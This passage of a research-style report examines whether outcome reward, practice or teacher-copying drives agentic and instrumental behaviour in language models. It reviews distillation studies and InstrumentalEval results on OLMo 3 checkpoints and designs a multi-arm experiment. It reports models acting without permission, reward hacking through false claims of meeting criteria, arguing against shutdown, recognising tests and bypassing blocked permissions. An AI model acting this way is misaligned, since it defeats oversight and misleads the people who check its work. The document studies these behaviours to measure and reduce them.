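The largest set included about 98,000 wrong answers, which reinforcement learning would not reward and which made up about 70% of the data. Adding them still helped, perhaps because a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. Supervised fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the data came from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger one. A separate check suggested that the benefit did not come simply from more computation.

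Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare methods of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, many of them uncommon. Larger sets of answers covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more often in other subjects. Rare behaviour could matter in the same way for agency. If a teacher works around an obstacle in only one attempt out of fifty, a small set of demonstrations for arm A may not include an example.

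Some of the measured gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the reward-trained model 45.7% and the model trained on the 14-billion-parameter model's answers 1.1%. Guessing should give about 10%, so the last model probably failed to give most of its answers in the expected form.

The three studies that fine-tuned a model on text from reinforcement learning show that training on fixed data can preserve much of reinforcement learning's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues matched reinforcement learning's balance of new learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues came close, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting. Hou and colleagues matched the general reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning once they used enough data.

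In all three cases, though, outcome reward had shaped the model that wrote the text. These results show that a student can sometimes get the benefits of reinforcement learning without practising, but not that those benefits would exist without reward. In an experiment on agency, the model in arm A could likewise learn much of an outcome-trained teacher's behaviour, which would leave little for arm B to add.

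### What these results mean for agency

Training on a model's own states is a serious alternative to outcome reward as an explanation for agentic behaviour. It seems to reduce forgetting when the data is selected by outcome, and it helped student models with harder arithmetic even without that selection. The same practice might also teach a model to keep going after a failed test.

None of these experiments tested that, because they measured accuracy, forgetting and answer length. Even the tool-use task in *RL's Razor* was scored only on whether the model wrote the correct calls. The main distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues used short answers, whereas an agent might write thousands of tokens and receive dozens of tool results. The best-controlled evidence comes from short tasks, although the case for practice is strongest in long tasks where the model can repair a mistake.

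Forgetting could also affect agency directly. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests when they measured forgetting, because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. If arm A forgot more of its safety training than arm B, it might be more likely to work around a blocked permission. Practice would then seem to make models less agentic, even though the difference arose because arm A lost restraints that arm B kept. Measuring safety and general ability in every arm before and after training would help researchers detect this.

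## Measuring agentic behaviour and reading the results

No published study appears to compare offline distillation, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning on a measure of agency. Two related studies compare some of these methods, but neither examines how a model pursues a goal. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gave student models either supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, followed by reinforcement learning in which a judge model checked answers against a list of criteria. The fine-tuned students often claimed in their answers to have met the criteria, which can mislead the judge, while the distilled students showed few signs of such reward hacking. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that a small student acquired more of a teacher's resistance to attacks through on-policy distillation than through offline distillation.

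The closest evidence is in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026). They used reverse KL to distil a teacher into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on household tasks in a text simulation. The teacher had learned these tasks through outcome reward. They then tested the student on simulated customer service, where an agent often has to ask the customer for information or permission before using a tool.

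The student's success rate in customer service fell from 41.5% to 6.6% after distillation. In 55.8% of attempts, it made a tool call that depended on information or permission it had not yet received, compared with 0.5% before distillation and 0.38% for the teacher. A judge model identified these calls, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 118 of 120 cases.

The student acted without permission in customer service. This looks agentic, but the student could not have copied it from how the teacher behaves there. It may have learned to act whenever it lacked information, because every observation in the household simulation follows an action. In a typical failure, it wrote a request for the customer's ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID that appears in the tool's documentation. The customer never saw the request because the test software does not deliver text that accompanies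 a tool call.

The teacher's reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to the low success rate in customer service. Kong and colleagues repeated the distillation without the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen most, relative to the others, during the teacher's reinforcement learning. After 20 updates, the success rate was 29.9%, compared with 11.5% when they used every token. Weaker training alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement. The omitted tokens carried about 41% of the training signal, but omitting other tokens with a similar share gave a success rate of only 5.9%.

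None of this separates practice from copying, because Kong and colleagues did not train a student by offline distillation or with outcome reward.

### InstrumentalEval and the OLMo 3 checkpoints

A study of one model at successive stages of training is a better starting point for an experiment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model whose developer published checkpoints from each stage. The paper used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people.

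In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics may disrupt it. The prompt asks the model for its plan, including any steps that humans might not notice. GPT-4o scores each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 count as instrumental. The test therefore measures stated plans rather than actions taken with real tools.

He, Li and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely than other models to pursue instrumental goals. Separately developed models also differ in size, data and safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reward.

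Results can conflict even between related models. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) ran the test on several versions of Qwen3. With a prompt that encouraged the models to preserve their ability to act, the reasoning version scored about 10 points higher than the ordinary chat version at 4 billion parameters, but about 8 points lower at 30 billion. Changing the prompt to demand transparency and acceptance of human overrides lowered the larger chat model's rate from 81.7% to 2.8%.

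Following one model through training avoids many of these differences:

| Stage of OLMo-3-7B-Think | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
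| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, states that for OLMo 3 the better response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

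Alparslan and colleagues describe a rate that rises during preference training and early reinforcement learning, then falls. However, most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The nine checkpoints they tested from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost the same as after preference training. Step 200 has the highest rate, but the neighbouring checkpoints, at steps 175 and 275, had rates of 34.2% and 38.2%.

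If the true rate stayed at 38% and each checkpoint gave 76 independent answers, the highest of nine measured rates would average about 46%. The real noise is smaller because the checkpoints reuse the same scenarios, so there may have been a brief peak. The later fall is larger and lasts for several checkpoints, so it is better evidence that reinforcement learning changed something.

### Weaknesses in the OLMo 3 evidence

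The full series of checkpoints comes from one training run of one model. The 32-billion-parameter version also became less instrumental, falling from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training, but it belongs to the same model family, and Alparslan and colleagues tested none of its intermediate checkpoints.

A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of labels on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% for the final model. The paper takes the high agreement for the final model as support for the fall.

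The published figures suggest that the second judge, Gemini, provides little support for GPT-4o's labels. The 88.2% agreement on the final model equals the share of responses that GPT-4o labelled as not instrumental, and the average gap between the two judges' scores, 0.224, equals GPT-4o's average score. At the other checkpoints, the agreement and the share GPT-4o labelled as not instrumental differ by at most three items. The simplest explanation is that Gemini scored almost every response near zero. Agreement would then rise whenever GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, whether or not its labels were correct.

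The length limit is also a problem because OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Alparslan and colleagues stopped each response after 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the judge would have seen less of their final plans, and the rate could have fallen without any change in the plans.

The abstract and main text also give different p-values for the fall from supervised fine-tuning to the final model. The abstract gives 0.015 from a t-test and 0.03 from a rank test, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests are one-sided and can detect only a fall, although the theory in question predicts a rise. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values.

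Other changes during training could explain parts of the trajectory. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that preference training raised an OLMo 3 model's rate of harmful responses to a group of role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%. InstrumentalEval also uses role-play, so the early rise might reflect a greater willingness to go along with it. The rise and the fall may also have different causes. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that in Tülu 3, another open model, habits learned in supervised fine-tuning sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, with no clear pattern.

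A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of this in the same OLMo 3 models, using prompts from an honesty test. A judge found at least weak signs in 3.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses after supervised fine-tuning, 2.5% after preference training and 3.2% at the end of training. These changes are small, so test recognition is an unlikely explanation for the fall. It remains possible, because what the models wrote correlated only weakly with an internal signal of being tested. The explanation is more plausible for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the rate rose from 3.8% after preference training to 6.1% at the end.

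### Adding distillation arms to OLMo 3

All six arms could start from the supervised checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers have run reinforcement learning from this checkpoint for 1,000 steps without preference training in between, which shows that arm E is feasible. They chose the training problems separately for each starting checkpoint, but in this experiment every arm should get the same problems.

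The supervised checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version could serve as the unrewarded teacher if its training data contains no text from reward-trained models. It gives instrumental responses to 35.5% of the scenarios, compared with 25.0% for the student. A student that copied it perfectly would therefore rise by 10.5 percentage points even if practice had no effect. Arms A and B share the teacher, so the difference between them would still measure the effect of practice.

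For the other row of the crossed design, a finished model from arm E could teach new copies of the supervised checkpoint. It would confound the comparison less than the released final model, which also went through preference training.

If the measured behaviour never rises in arm E, the rise in the released model probably came from preference training. If it does rise in arm E, the distillation arms can help explain why. A similar rise in arm B but not in arm A would suggest that practice is enough to cause it. A rise in both would point to copying the teacher or to the training tasks. If the behaviour rises only in arms D and E, outcome reward becomes the most likely cause.

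**Explaining the fall.** Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct mathematics and code gives a model little reason to seek power, and that this training may narrow its behaviour towards rewarded patterns. If they are right, instrumental behaviour should fall in arms D and E but not in arms B and C. If it falls as much in arm B as in arm E, the student does not need an outcome reward to become less instrumental. Arm A would then show whether it needs practice.

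Each arm needs several checkpoints because which model scores higher can depend on when they are compared. The reward-trained model was 21 points above the supervised one at step 200 but 13 points below it at the end of training.

Arms can also differ only in speed. Suppose arms C and E both follow the published trajectory, but C does so four times as fast. After 200 updates, E would be at 46.1%, while C would be at 22.4%, the value the released model reached at step 800. Comparing the arms at that point would show a gap of about 24 points, due entirely to the difference in speed.

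Some changes appear only after the model has learned its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly. This misalignment appeared late in training, after performance on the main task had nearly stopped improving, and occurred consistently across runs in only 2 of 12 open models.

The researchers could choose an early and a late window before training, such as steps 100 to 400 and 1,000 to 1,400, and afterwards average the results from several checkpoints in each. This reduces noise and prevents them from picking the highest point after seeing the results. The plots against task score and KL described earlier would help with differences in speed.

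### Measuring more than written plans

InstrumentalEval would need some changes for this experiment. The length limit should allow nearly every response to finish, and researchers should count unfinished responses separately. To check the judges, people should label a sample of responses from every arm, including responses that the judges disagree about. Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately would show whether a model has stopped considering a plan or has only stopped recommending it.

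*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Results for the six kinds of scenario in InstrumentalEval should therefore be reported separately, although each kind has too few items to support strong conclusions.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used 36 scenarios in which a model faces shutdown or replacement over up to eight turns. Supervised training on single-turn examples was enough to make models argue for their own continued operation, so such arguments alone are not evidence of outcome reward.

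The experiment also needs tests in which the student can act. When the student is denied a permission, researchers can record whether it stops, asks for access, finds a permitted alternative or bypasses the block. They should also run the same task without the block, because a student that cannot do the task at all may look cautious.

The number of actions alone is not enough to measure persistence, because an agent stuck in a loop also takes many actions. When Kong and colleagues distilled a teacher that had learned to solve mathematics problems with code, the student's average number of actions in the household tasks rose from 13.0 to 18.9. The share of actions that exactly repeated the previous one fell from 4.5% to 0.7%. After an action that had no effect, the student tried something different 94.3% of the time, up from 90.8%. Together, these results show that the student kept searching.

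### How many items and training runs are needed

The exact version of McNemar's test is a simple way to compare two checkpoints on the same items. It uses only the items whose label changed. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final 7-billion-parameter model, 13 items stopped being instrumental and 3 became instrumental. If neither direction were more likely, this would be like tossing a coin 16 times:

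- Chance of at most 3 heads = (1 + 16 + 120 + 560)/65,536, or about 0.011.
- Two-sided p-value = 2 × 0.011, or about 0.02.

The same test gives weaker support to other parts of the trajectory:

| Comparison with supervised fine-tuning | Items gained | Items lost | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, preference training | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 7B, step 200 | 22 | 6 | 0.004 |
| 7B, final model | 3 | 13 | 0.02 |
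| 32B, final model | 7 | 17 | 0.06 |

*p-values calculated from the counts that Alparslan and colleagues published.*

Step 200 has the smallest p-value of the 15 comparisons. A cautious correction for picking out the smallest is to multiply it by 15, which gives about 0.06. The final model does not need this correction if it was the planned end point.

Comparing results on the same items also makes an estimate more precise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this. For the fall in the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, is about 5.0 points when results are paired by item and 6.2 when they are not. Pairing reduces the standard error here about as much as using 50% more items would.

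If the trials are independent and unpaired, the number per arm needed to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20% is:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.1)², or about 196.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 76 independent trials per arm, that chance drops to about 41%.

Sampling several responses to each item helps because one response can be unrepresentative. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which random sampling changed models' safety decisions on about a quarter of prompts. But responses to the same item are not independent. If their correlation is 0.5, 760 responses made up of ten for each of 76 items contain about as much information as 138 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for such repetition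 can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

More items cannot replace more training runs. Two runs of the same arm can behave differently because of random choices in training, so a precise measurement of one run from each arm does not show that the methods differ. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the standard error of a difference between two arms is 5 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs per arm:

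| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval around the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 points | ±11.3 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | ±7.3 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | ±4.7 points |

These figures assume that the test measures each run's rate exactly, so real intervals would be wider. Detecting the 3-point practice effect from the earlier invented example would take about 45 runs per arm.

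The 5-point figure is an assumption, and published figures for variation between runs differ widely. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of coding scores across three reinforcement-learning runs was about 1 point or less. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the random seed changed. In Dang and colleagues' plan-writing experiment, the standard deviation across the three runs was about 26 points. Behaviour may vary more than accuracy, so a pilot should measure the behaviour being studied.

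A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Researchers with a fixed budget may learn more from many runs of a small model than from a few runs of a large one.

### Result patterns and rival readings

To support a claim that two arms are equivalent, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, because a statistically non-significant difference does not show equivalence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

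Suppose the researchers set the limit at 5 points and arm B scores 1 point above arm A. With ten runs per arm and the same 5-point standard deviation, the 90% interval used in an equivalence test extends from −2.9 to 4.9, so any practice effect is probably within the limit. With three runs per arm, it extends from −7.7 to 9.7, so the result is inconclusive.

Each pattern in the table assumes that the arms passed their acceptance tests. "Above" means more agentic on the chosen measure. The directions reverse for a fall such as the one in OLMo 3.

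| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival reading to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| B above A with an unrewarded teacher | Practice makes the student more agentic | Arm A trained badly, or arm B only writes longer responses |
| D above C, with A, B and C equal | Outcome reward makes the student more agentic | Arm D is simply better at the tasks |
| C above B, with A and B equal | Reverse KL changes the behaviour | Repetition or low entropy looks like persistence |
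| A and B equal, and both above the starting model | The student copied its teacher | Any training on these tasks has the same effect |
| A and B above the starting model only with a reward-trained teacher | Habits learned through reward can pass to a student that receives none | The teachers differ in style, skill or practice |
| B above A only with a reward-trained teacher | Practice helps the student copy such habits but has no effect of its own | The unrewarded teacher gives poor labels after the student's mistakes |
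| Distilled students far above both the teacher and the starting model | Training on one kind of task changed behaviour on another | The test software mishandles the student's output |
| All arms rise and then fall | The tasks or the length of training cause both changes | A length limit or a judge that reacts to style |
| No difference between arms | Any effects are smaller than the preset limit | Failed training, an insensitive test or too few runs |

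In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, only the reward-trained teachers improved their students' accuracy, in both model families tested. If only reward-trained teachers changed their students' agency, that would show only that something in the teachers' extra training matters. Adding the third teacher suggested earlier, which has practised without reward, would help show whether the reward is responsible.

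An invented set of results for OLMo 3 shows how to combine these readings. With an unrewarded teacher and ten runs per arm, suppose the average rates in the late window are:

| Arm | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| A | 31% |
| B | 30% |
| C | 29% |
| D | 17% |
| E | 14% |

The rates in arms A to C are within 2 points of each other, while the rate in arm D, which adds outcome reward, is 12 points lower than in arm C. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the 95% interval for that drop is about 7 to 17 points, so outcome reward would be the best explanation for it. Arms A to C are also above the student's original 25.0%, probably because they copied a teacher with a rate of 35.5%.

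Before accepting this interpretation, the researchers would need to check whether arm D's responses had become longer, whether human labels showed the same fall, and whether the student had also stopped bypassing blocks in the action tests. If only its written plans had changed, outcome reward might have taught it to write differently without making it less likely to bypass blocks.
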